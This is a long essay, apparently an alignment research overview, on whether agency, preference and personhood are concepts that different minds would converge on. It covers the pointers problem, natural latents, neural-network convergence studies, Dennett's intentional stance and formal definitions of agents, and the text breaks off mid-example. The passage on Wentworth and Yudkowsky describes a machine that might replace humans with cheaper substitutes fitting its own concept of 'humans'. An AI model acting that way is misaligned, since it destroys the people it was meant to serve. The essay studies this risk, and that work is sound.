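# Whether agency, preference and personhood are natural abstractions

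## What pointing at human values presupposes, and how to test a concept

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would come to use if they studied the same world. Temperature is the usual example, since a physicist, a cook and an alien would all have some use for it. The term comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want, and researchers disagree about how many human concepts qualify. Agency, preference and personhood are among the hard cases. Roughly, an agent is a system that steers outcomes towards a goal, and a person is a being that matters for its own sake, but philosophers dispute which things meet either description. If the world determines what these words refer to, a machine that learns enough about the world could work out what they refer to without help. Otherwise, somebody has to choose what they refer to, and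 that choice becomes part of the machine's instructions.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People value things they never observe. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. The object of that hope is a latent variable in the person's world model. A world model is a mind's internal picture of what produces its observations, and a latent variable is anything in that picture that the mind infers rather than observes directly. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since only light reaches the eye.

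A machine that serves this person has its own world model and must find in it whatever matches the stranger's happiness. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible futures is not enough. Wentworth imagines two worlds that look alike in the pictures, although in one of them a genocide is under way in a country that the news ignores. The person ranks the two alike, and the machine may conclude that people object to genocide only when it is reported. The machine also can't simply adopt the person's own model, because it would inherit the model's mistakes and predict badly. But some things the person values, such as the happiness of ghosts, may have no definition outside that model. Wentworth locates the difficulty in the "pointers" and not in the "values".

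A person may value the happiness of people they will never meet. To promote that happiness, a machine has to determine which beings are people and what in them counts as happiness, or as getting what they want. It must also have identified the valuer, by treating some part of the physical world as an agent and attributing this preference to it rather than another. Pointing a machine at human values requires answers to all of these questions, before anyone asks how to weigh one person's values against another's.

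Wentworth's own model of the problem takes most of the answers as given. It assumes that the human is an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities on evidence, maximises expected utility, and has a perfectly sharp boundary with the surroundings. This is a fair simplification for isolating the trouble with pointers, but even a complete solution for trees and strangers would leave open how to find the agent who values them.

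### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Some pointers clearly work. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about the next. Wentworth generalises from cases like this, arguing that dealing with a distant part of the world requires only a summary of it, usually a short one. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on roughly the same ones.

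A box of gas shows why one might believe it. In *The Plan* (2025), a research update with David Lorell, Wentworth points out that every collision between molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their motion. Soon the only facts about the starting state that help with prediction are the number of molecules, the volume, and the quantities that collisions conserve, such as the total energy. A superintelligence with any uncertainty about the initial positions would face the same limit as a human, because the argument depends on the gas and hardly at all on the observer's mind.

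Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects much less convergence where it matters. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gives Yudkowsky's side a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right. If the hypothesis fails badly, a machine that cares about keeping humans around will care about its own concept of "humans", and may replace existing humans with something that fits that concept equally well but takes fewer resources.

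In a reply below the post, Yudkowsky writes that it would be no surprise to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he sees a problem with concepts whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them. For example, a machine without anything like effort may have no category for "easy to understand". Yudkowsky calls these concepts reflective and puts human values among them. Another commenter answers that anyone who predicts human behaviour must model human internals anyway, so a good predictor should end up with human values as fairly explicit variables. The commenter adds that this gives no reason to expect the machine to share those values.

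That answer is more persuasive for some concepts than for others. Knowing whether a creature is pursuing food helps predict its movements. Whether the creature matters for its own sake predicts nothing about how it moves, although knowing who believes it matters may help a good deal in predicting how others treat it. If Yudkowsky's division is right, we would therefore expect different minds to share a concept of agency more readily than a concept of personhood.

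### Natural kinds

Philosophers have long used the related term "natural kind" for a grouping that exists independently of how people classify things, such as gold or electrons. Species fit the simplest versions of this idea badly because no single trait belongs to every member. The philosopher of science Richard Boyd proposed an account that suits them better, in which a kind can be a cluster of properties that a common cause tends to keep together. A three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog because the ancestry and development that give most dogs four legs and a bark also shaped it.

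Some natural kinds are also natural abstractions, but calling something a natural kind is a claim about causes, while calling it a natural abstraction is a prediction about which concepts minds will use. A species of deep-sea microbe may have all the causal unity Boyd requires, even if few minds ever need a concept of it. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) notes that stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats all seat one person. Any creature with a human-shaped body might find the concept of a chair useful, yet no mechanism keeps the properties of chairs together. "Person" could turn out to be like "dog", whose shared properties do have a mechanism behind them, or like "chair", and we couldn't tell which just from finding that everyone used the word.

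### Natural latents and the translation theorem

Predicting what minds will do requires some account of when a concept in one mind must also appear in another. A long-standing worry, associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, is that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have quite different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents* that part of the structure must match under certain conditions.

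Their setting has two reasoners, Alice and Bob, and two bodies of observation, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations but explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever the two observations have to do with each other runs through Λ.
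- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine Λ, so that H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Here H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B.

By the theorem, if Alice's concept Λ is a natural latent, then it is a function of any latent variable Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Bob's variable may carry much more information, but Alice's concept can still be computed from it.

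The proof for the exact case starts from redundancy, which means that Λ can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so the two results are independent too. But the results are equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary. So for each value of Bob's variable there is exactly one value of Λ.

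The converse also holds, so the conditions are necessary for the guarantee as well as sufficient. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ share, and he could equally use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover every choice Bob could make, Λ must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observations, each can translate the other's without loss.

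Boyd's clusters need not pass this test, because a common cause tends to produce mediation but can easily fail to produce redundancy. Influenza, for example, causes fever, cough and aching muscles. These symptoms are roughly independent of one another once we know that the patient has the virus, so mediation holds. But a fever alone does not establish influenza, so redundancy over single symptoms fails.

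### A set-point and a coin

Suppose the owner of a thermostat has set it to 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and an outsider considers the four settings equally likely. The outsider's uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The outsider has one temperature log from Monday and one from Tuesday. The heating works well enough that the outsider can work out the setting from either log alone. Other influences on the temperature, such as open windows and passing clouds, are independent between the two days.

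Both conditions hold exactly. Redundancy holds because either log alone reduces the uncertainty about the set-point from 2 bits to 0. Mediation holds because the logs share 2 bits of information, but share none once the set-point is known. Suppose Bob models the same house without a set-point, using the angle of a dial and the age of a battery. If his variables account for the whole connection between Monday and Tuesday, we can calculate the set-point from them.

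Now suppose that someone turns the dial overnight to one of the four values at random. Monday's log still determines Monday's setting, but Tuesday's log provides none of the 2 bits needed to identify it. Treating the two settings as a single variable does not help, because the pair carries 4 bits and each log provides only 2 of them. The logs now share no information, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

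Change in the dial is a problem only when the earlier setting can't be recovered from the later record. If the owner always moves the dial up one step at midnight, and from 21 back to 18, we can still work out Monday's setting from Tuesday's log. But if there is even a one-in-ten chance that someone moved the dial to one of the other three values, Tuesday's log leaves about 0.63 bits of uncertainty about Monday's setting. A person's wishes can also change overnight, so anyone who hopes to treat a preference as a natural latent has to say over what period.

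Few real cases meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for error. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation with no error. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines that median, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty.

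A rough estimate gives the same figure. The two batches are likely to disagree only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of the possible biases fall in that range, where the median carries close to 1 bit of information. The general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the coin's bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. Only one of the two batches contributes any error, so a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058 bits.

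For the thermostat with a one-in-ten chance of a new setting, the general formula allows an error of about 1.25 bits out of 2, which is a weak guarantee. Calling a concept "approximately natural" therefore means little unless the size of the error is also given.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and on their predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each must also have a latent variable that accounts for everything linking the two parts. Even then, many pairs of observations have no natural latent.

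For temperature, how we divide the system hardly matters, since almost any two separate chunks of the gas will do. For agents, people may disagree about the division itself. One observer compares a woman's conduct on Monday with her conduct on Tuesday and infers a stable set of wishes. Another compares two departments of the company she works for and infers the company's strategy. A third compares two regions of her brain. Each may find a natural latent, but the theorem guarantees translation only between people who share a division, and it does not establish which division is better.

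How the data are divided also affects the error bound. In Wentworth and Lorell's example of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, treating the rolls as two blocks of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observations, because the error grows with the number of observations. For clusters such as "dog", one must also choose the axes along which to measure similarity, as a commenter on the earlier post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* observes. Condensation, a rival theory of how minds come to share concepts, also needs a common starting point. According to *Condensation and Relevance*, it assumes that the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

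*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs, teacups and coins and very rarely addressing concepts like friendship or goodness, which an account of human values would need. It proposes a graded list of test cases that runs from balls and oranges through a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness. A commenter adds that the definitions of words such as "honesty", "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement of good or bad. The same is true of "person" in the sense of a being that counts for its own sake. A latent variable could capture every regularity in how a creature behaves without capturing whether it counts in that sense.

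### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) attacks the hypothesis more directly. Its author argues that when two systems share a concept, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will have a concept of blue. Different goals also lead to different concepts. In one example, two players of a game on a six-by-six grid have the same view of the board and the same tight memory limit. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white rim and a black centre. The author expects the first player to form the concept "top half" and the second to form "rim". If convergence requires the same senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, the hypothesis is only that identical systems form the same concepts.

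A commenter on the essay concedes the point about surroundings but disputes most of the rest. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet they have concepts of both because they became capable enough to build instruments. The commenter argues that different goals should not matter either, as long as those goals require general-purpose abilities and the system acquires them. If capable systems with different goals failed to converge, the commenter adds, that would be about the clearest possible evidence against the hypothesis.

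This makes the hypothesis non-trivial, because it now rules something out. The grid game becomes weak evidence, since playing it doesn't require general abilities. But being able to learn a concept is still different from using it. Researchers needed years of deliberate study to understand the dance honeybees use to indicate where nectar is. A capable machine could presumably learn the human concept of a person in the same way, if its designers told it to. They would then have to tell it whose concept to study, which raises the original problem again.

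A related objection is that an abstraction may be natural only at a particular scale. Temperature summarises a gas only after enough collisions; over a short enough interval, and with fine enough instruments, the positions of individual molecules still matter. Calling temperature natural therefore assumes a timescale. This makes the abstraction relative but hardly arbitrary, because at the everyday scale no other summary predicts as well. The same may be true of agents, with cells, bodies and firms each being good summaries at their own scale. A machine told to serve "the agents" would still need to know which scale its designers meant.

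### What neural networks share

Convergence is partly an empirical matter, and neural networks are convenient to compare because researchers can look inside them. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. They found each picture's ten nearest neighbours inside an image model and its caption's ten nearest inside a language model, then measured the overlap. Stronger language models overlapped more with the image model.

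Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide networks look similar partly by chance. Deep networks do too, because researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. They shuffled the pictures and captions to measure this chance similarity, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of neighbours. They concluded that the networks place the same items close together but do not share an overall structure. They regard this as a refinement of the 2024 hypothesis rather than a refutation.

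In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that image and language models agree even about which items are neighbours, at least in fine detail. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the closest one per cent, and for a picture of a car they may be whatever other vehicles are available. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models that handle the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The image model's nearest neighbours were cars in the same pose, while the language model's were captions about the same make. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Agreement on broad categories held steady throughout.

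The proposed explanations for convergence are compatible with both sides of the argument about observers. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) calls the extent of convergence unclear and lists three proposed causes: training favours simple solutions, larger networks have more solutions in common, and few representations can serve many tasks at once. The third cause fits the reply about general-purpose abilities. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) instead proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity independently trained networks reliably show. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) studies people, using a method that recovers a shared space directly from different individuals' neural data, but agreement within one species is weak evidence that alien minds would agree.

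Networks seem to agree that dogs are unlike cars, but disagree about how to arrange things within a category. For agency, preference and personhood, this pattern is more useful than the averages, because disputes about persons are usually about marginal cases, where this evidence for convergence is weakest. None of these studies tested "agent" or "person". The networks also all learned from photographs and text that people made, so some of their agreement may reflect human interests rather than the structure of the world.

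### Four checks

A value target is the full specification of whose preferences or interests a system serves and how it combines them. Before adding a concept to a value target, we can ask four questions about it.

1. Does the verdict survive a change of frame? A frame is the set of modelling choices that come before the question: which variables to track, where to put the boundary, which goals to consider. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as rational, is one such choice. If a thermostat is an agent in one frame and a switch in another, the frame has done part of the work.

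2. Do independent minds converge? Infants, animals, other societies and neural networks can all supply evidence, in proportion to how independent they really are. Two networks that learned from the same web pages are closer to one witness than to two.

3. Do mediation and redundancy hold? This requires naming the observations, the division between them and the size of the error. The set-point passes over two days on which nobody touches the dial, and fails when someone resets it at random.

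4. Does more evidence shrink the disputed margin? If two people disagree about whether the thermostat stands at 20 or 21, another day's log will settle it. A borderline case is different: the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, and two people may agree on every fact about a patient in an irreversible coma and still disagree about whether the patient is a person. Where further facts leave the margin as wide as before, a machine cannot close it by learning more about the world.

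## Deciding whether agency lies in the system or in the description

There are at least three ways to predict what a chess computer will do next. An engineer could in principle work it out from the voltages and the laws of physics. A programmer could assume that the parts work as designed and step through the instructions. An opponent assumes that the computer wants to win and looks for its best move. Dennett calls these the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. Each takes less work than the one before but is more likely to give a wrong prediction. A loose wire can ruin a prediction from the design stance, and a bad program can ruin one from the intentional stance by making moves that no sensible player would consider.

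The intentional stance works well on chess computers, dogs and people, but philosophers disagree about why. It may work because such systems have goals and beliefs inside them, or because their behaviour has a pattern that shows up only when we describe it in terms of goals and beliefs. On a third view, the stance is just one optional way of interpreting a system. If the third view is right, a machine built to detect agents will find different ones depending on how its designers set up the search.

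### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The test does not involve minds, and he illustrates it with a picture of 900 dots. The picture has ten rows of ninety, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black bars appear. A program then flips some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending "bars, with the following exceptions" may take fewer.

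Besides the few bits that describe the bars, an ideal code needs about 73 bits to record the exceptions when 1 per cent of the 900 dots are flipped, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent the dots are random, so the code needs all 900 bits and the pattern is gone. A cruder code might record each flipped dot with a ten-bit address. At 10 per cent noise, the addresses of the 90 flipped dots take 900 bits, which is no shorter than listing every dot, so anyone relying on that code would wrongly conclude that there were no bars.

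Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to extend his discussion from patterns of dots to minds. At every tick, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and turns off otherwise. The rule does not refer to movement, but a five-cell shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and other shapes "eat" gliders. One could build a general-purpose computer from such shapes, on a grid of roughly ten trillion cells, and have it play chess.

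Someone who knew only the rule of Conway's Game of Life could perfectly predict the moves of a chess player built in it, but they would have to follow trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or about a billion billion updates per move. If they recognised that it was playing chess, they could just look for a good move. That prediction might be wrong, because the program may play badly or a stray glider may wreck the machinery, but it takes vastly less computation. Dennett thinks we save about as much computation when we predict that a person will duck if we throw a brick at them.

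More than one description can pass this test. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Suppose each makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 90, of which 80 are right, and each is right on five of the other ten, so each gets 85 right. Both attribute their misses to noise, and if there is no pattern in which of them is right when they disagree, neither can use the results to improve. Dennett concludes that both have found a real pattern and that no deeper fact settles which set of beliefs is Ella's. They can disagree even about something as serious as whether she will take her own life.

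Dennett accepts that some interpretations are better than others. An interpreter who has to say that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil has the weaker case. He also accepts that examining her brain closely in the last moments would favour one interpreter, but replies that this means moving to the design or physical stance. That reply works for Brown and Jones, who can use only the intentional stance. A machine that could also examine the brain might be able to decide between their interpretations, if the brain contains anything that corresponds to a belief.

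### Agency as inner structure

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentences the brain stores in a "language of thought", and that behaviour is untidy because slips and interference disturb a tidy process. The bar pictures were made in the same way, by adding noise to perfect bars. Dennett answers with pictures made in nearly the opposite way. He starts with blurry clusters of dots and repeatedly changes each small group of neighbouring dots to the colour of its majority. This produces crisp bars, although there were none at the start. Dennett suspects that language does something similar, making messy brain states look like definite beliefs because words are discrete.

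Ned Block gives a better argument for inner structure in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long conversation in which one party gives sensible replies. A machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He doesn't require that processing to be human, and says Martians who behaved like us would still be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently.

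Philosophers have disputed this in two ways. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds instead that a system whose inputs and outputs match those of a brain has the same cognitive properties, whatever lies in between. His example is a human body run by a huge set of spreadsheets, in which one column lists possible states of the senses, the next gives the bodily response, and a third gives the number of the sheet to open next. The body behaves exactly as it did with its brain.

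Block's look-up table is less of a problem for agency than for intelligence. A body controlled by the table would still walk to the shop and go round a fence on the way, so it steers outcomes towards a goal in the ordinary sense. No one could build the table anyway. If each of twenty remarks can take a thousand forms, it needs 10⁶⁰ branches, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real system with such abilities must produce its behaviour from something far more compact, so Block's case is little help in deciding which actual systems are agents. It matters more when we ask whether a system has wishes of its own that deserve to be served.

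### Agency as a higher-level pattern

Work on levels of description supports Dennett's view that the pattern in the behaviour is real and needs no matching structure in the head. The philosopher Christian List and the mathematician Marcus Pivato have argued that a system can have real chances at a higher level even if its smallest parts obey deterministic laws, because one higher-level state covers many lower-level states that can lead to different futures. In the Game of Life, the cells fix the chess player's next move, but the same chess position may correspond to many arrangements of cells, some of which lead to castling and others to a queen exchange. The system therefore has options as a chess player that it lacks as a grid of cells. List has used similar reasoning to defend free will.

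But there are many ways to lump states together, and some are absurd. With a long enough codebook, we could read a grandmaster's chess game in the flickering of a fire. Millhouse (2021) addresses this with a criterion that measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. When a system really has the pattern, a short program can do the interpreting. The codebook for the fire would have to contain the whole game, so the game would come from the codebook rather than the fire.

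### Agency as an optional reading

The case for the third view is partly mathematical. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts with a complete account of how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, then looks for imaginary environments in which that behaviour would be the best possible. Each environment includes a success signal that the system can't see, and the best behaviour is whatever is most likely to produce at least one success. The environment so defined represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

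Every system has such a reading. In an environment where success is impossible, all behaviour is equally good, so even a stone behaves optimally. For any deterministic system, there is also an environment in which only its actual behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it permanently rules out success. A thermostat, for example, could be described as believing that a single missed click would make success impossible. Random behaviour can never be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which is optimal if the mixture is.

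The beliefs in these readings also need not be sensible forecasts. Suppose a system succeeds at its first step with probability 0.9 and then enters room X. If it fails, it enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. A second success is worth nothing, so the best policy is always to choose B. On one permitted reading, the system believes it is in Y, although an outside observer would put the chance at 10 per cent. Inferring beliefs from behaviour therefore also requires an assumption about goals.

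These results rule out defining an agent as anything we can describe as pursuing a goal. They don't refute Dennett, because the thermostat's "belief" is no shorter than a full record of its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to tell which readings are better, and suspect that this depends on limits on memory and computation.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the list could go on indefinitely. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, we can't tell whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole or wandering. They conclude that a numerical measure of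 goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

They also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the networks' goals are absent from their weights, because testing each network on a few examples from both tasks would presumably have revealed which one it had learned.

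The argument about the mouse is better, though experiments can answer part of it. We can swap the cheese for bread or feed the mouse first, and each test rules out some accounts of what the mouse wants. A measure of fit can still be objective. Dennett points out that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. How well the chart fits depends on the chart and the coast, not on the sailor's opinion.

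### Is agency a natural kind?

The same dispute arose in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI alignment researchers post. In *Agency is not a natural kind*, SJ Beard grants that agency is one of the most useful concepts we have for predicting behaviour, but objects to treating agents as a fundamentally different type of thing. People who do so tend to assume that a "real" agent maximises a utility function, a single numerical ranking of outcomes, and that humans are imperfect versions of this ideal.

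One argument that an agent should have a complete ranking of its options is that, without one, it can be led through a series of trades until it has paid to end up where it began. Beard answers that someone with no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can avoid this by refusing any swap that is not a clear improvement.

Beard drew inspiration from the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that a person's survival consists in other facts, such as continuity of memory and character. In some cases, such as stories about duplicated people, we may know all these facts and still wonder whether the original person has survived, but there is nothing left to discover. Beard thinks agency is similar. Asking whether a system is an agent is really asking how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" summarises the answer well for humans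 but may mislead us about AI systems.

Several commenters replied that the post conflates agency with utility maximisation. One pointed out that many theories of agency don't involve utility, and that if a natural kind is just a concept that a working science needs, agency qualifies as much as many biological concepts do. Beard agreed that the arguments about utility are really about rationality, but said that people often assume, without saying so, that agents will try to become rational.

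This objection is right about the maximisers. Beard's definition of a natural kind is also too demanding, because it requires either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to some degree. Dogs arguably meet neither condition, though on Boyd's account a common cause holds their properties together. Parfit's comparison explains how a question about a borderline case can remain open after all the facts are in, but it doesn't show that the clear cases are arbitrary.

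Another post from the same year, *We are confused about agency*, compares agency to biological life, which takes many forms but has shared principles and hard limits. One commenter described agents as an empirical cluster of things that learn, plan and steer towards narrow targets. This commenter readily counted a nematode worm and the company Amazon as agents, but was unsure about a thermostat. Another participant objected that the separation between an agent and everything else exists only in the observer's model. The reply was that the bonds inside a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, and that any sufficiently detailed model would have to include this difference.

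### Whether usefulness makes a concept objective

Most participants in these disputes agree that the concept of an agent is useful, but its usefulness could come from facts about the world or from facts about its users. Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This was good advice for people who might grow careless, but it would not help a computer calculate whether the uranium would start a chain reaction.

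Anyone who can't update every cell in the Game of Life saves effort by tracking gliders, whatever their senses or interests. Only a predictor with complete information and unlimited computing power could do without them, and no physical predictor has both. Higher-level descriptions of people and animals save even more effort, because we don't know their exact starting state. A description that saves effort for every limited predictor has about as strong a claim to objectivity as temperature does.

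The length of a description depends on the language, but only up to a point. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same data differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. Suppose an alien with no concept of a goal needs 10,000 bits to define one. If treating humans as goal-seekers then saves one bit per prediction, the savings equal the length of the definition after 10,000 predictions. A short record isn't enough to settle the matter, since 10,000 bits would far exceed any saving on a picture of 900 dots.

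For a system to count as an agent, an intentional description of it should have to improve on the best description without goals, not just on the raw data. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is much shorter than a year of a thermostat's temperature readings, but "it switches the heating on below 20" is just as short and mentions no wants. Intentional descriptions are easily better for humans and chess programs, but they offer little or no improvement for thermostats.

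Even this stricter test can end in a tie, since Brown and Jones both pass it. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* describes an ant colony that finds new routes when something blocks its path, and suggests that an economist might see the colony as a market. Prediction can therefore be a good reason to call something an agent without determining which goals it has, which matters when someone has to infer preferences from choices.

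Describing an AI system can change it, whereas Szilard's description of uranium made no difference to the uranium. Beard notes that if people describe AI systems as pursuing goals, those descriptions can end up in the systems' training data and become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The resulting pattern would be as real as any other by Dennett's test, even though the description had helped to produce it.

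## Applying formal definitions of an agent to the same cases

A formal definition of an agent is a procedure that takes a description of a system and returns a verdict or a score. We can see where the proposed definitions differ by applying them to the same six cases: a rock, a thermostat that heats a room when it is cold and stops when it is warm, a broken thermostat that heats whatever the reading, a bacterium that swims towards food, a person, and a company that sets prices.

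### A checklist

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a definition of agency in 2009, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) divides into four conditions. To count as an agent, a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adjust what it does in light of them.

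A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not, and neither is a rock rolling downhill. The broken thermostat fails because its readings no longer affect what it does. The working one passes only if the owner's setting counts as the thermostat's own goal. The bacterium, the person and the company all seem to pass, but each verdict depends on someone's judgement about what counts as an action or a goal.

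### Comparing an agent description with a device description

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace that judgement with a calculation. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action. If D is the probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and A is the probability that the agent descriptions give to it, then

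P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

provided that the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely.

The test case is an object that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It can be modelled as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent that heads for one of the balloons with an unknown error rate.

Suppose, for example, that the object enters a winding passage moving right, then goes two squares right, two up, two right and two up, and reaches a balloon. The other three balloons lie back the way it came. At every square, only one of the four possible moves leads towards the balloon ahead. The agent formula treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives eight best moves in a row a probability of 1/9. Each balloon has a 1/4 chance of being the goal, so A is about 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36. The other three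 goals add almost nothing to this total.

Under a device description, the move for each situation has to be learned. If a situation occurs n times and always leads to the same move, the probability of those moves is 6 × n!/(n + 3)!, which is 1/4 for one occurrence, 1/10 for two and 1/20 for three. On this journey, moving right with an open square ahead occurs three times, moving right with a wall ahead occurs twice, and three other situations occur once each. So D = 1/20 × 1/10 × (1/4)³ = 1/12,800. The odds are about 356 to 1 in favour of an agent.

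Now suppose the object is circling a small square on open floor and makes two more circuits, with a balloon far away in each corner of the grid. Each of four situations occurs twice, so D = (1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000. Whichever balloon we pick, only half of the eight moves bring the object closer, and A falls to 1/161,280. The odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of a device.

Orseau and colleagues found the same pattern in longer runs. Twenty-five steps of circling favoured a device over an agent by more than 100 million to 1, while a direct trip to a balloon favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. A trip of 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough, still strongly favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

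The result depends on which descriptions the observer compares. In one run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If agents had to keep a single goal, the device description was favoured by a factor of about a trillion. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the agent description was favoured by a factor of about 700 trillion. The odds also change if we include a device that can sense which way is open. In the winding passage, its rule would be to take the open way forward, and it would have followed that rule eight times out of eight. The same formula gives this a probability of 1/165, which cuts the odds for an agent from 356 to 1 to less than 5 to 1.

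The paper discusses some familiar systems informally. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, as we would expect from its two equally short descriptions. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is much easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its weights, although it only reacts to the current position.

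### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A test that looks only at what the rock does could mistake it for an agent, since it is perfectly suited to stopping the water.

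In the running example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way with probability 0.25. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse should switch to heading left.

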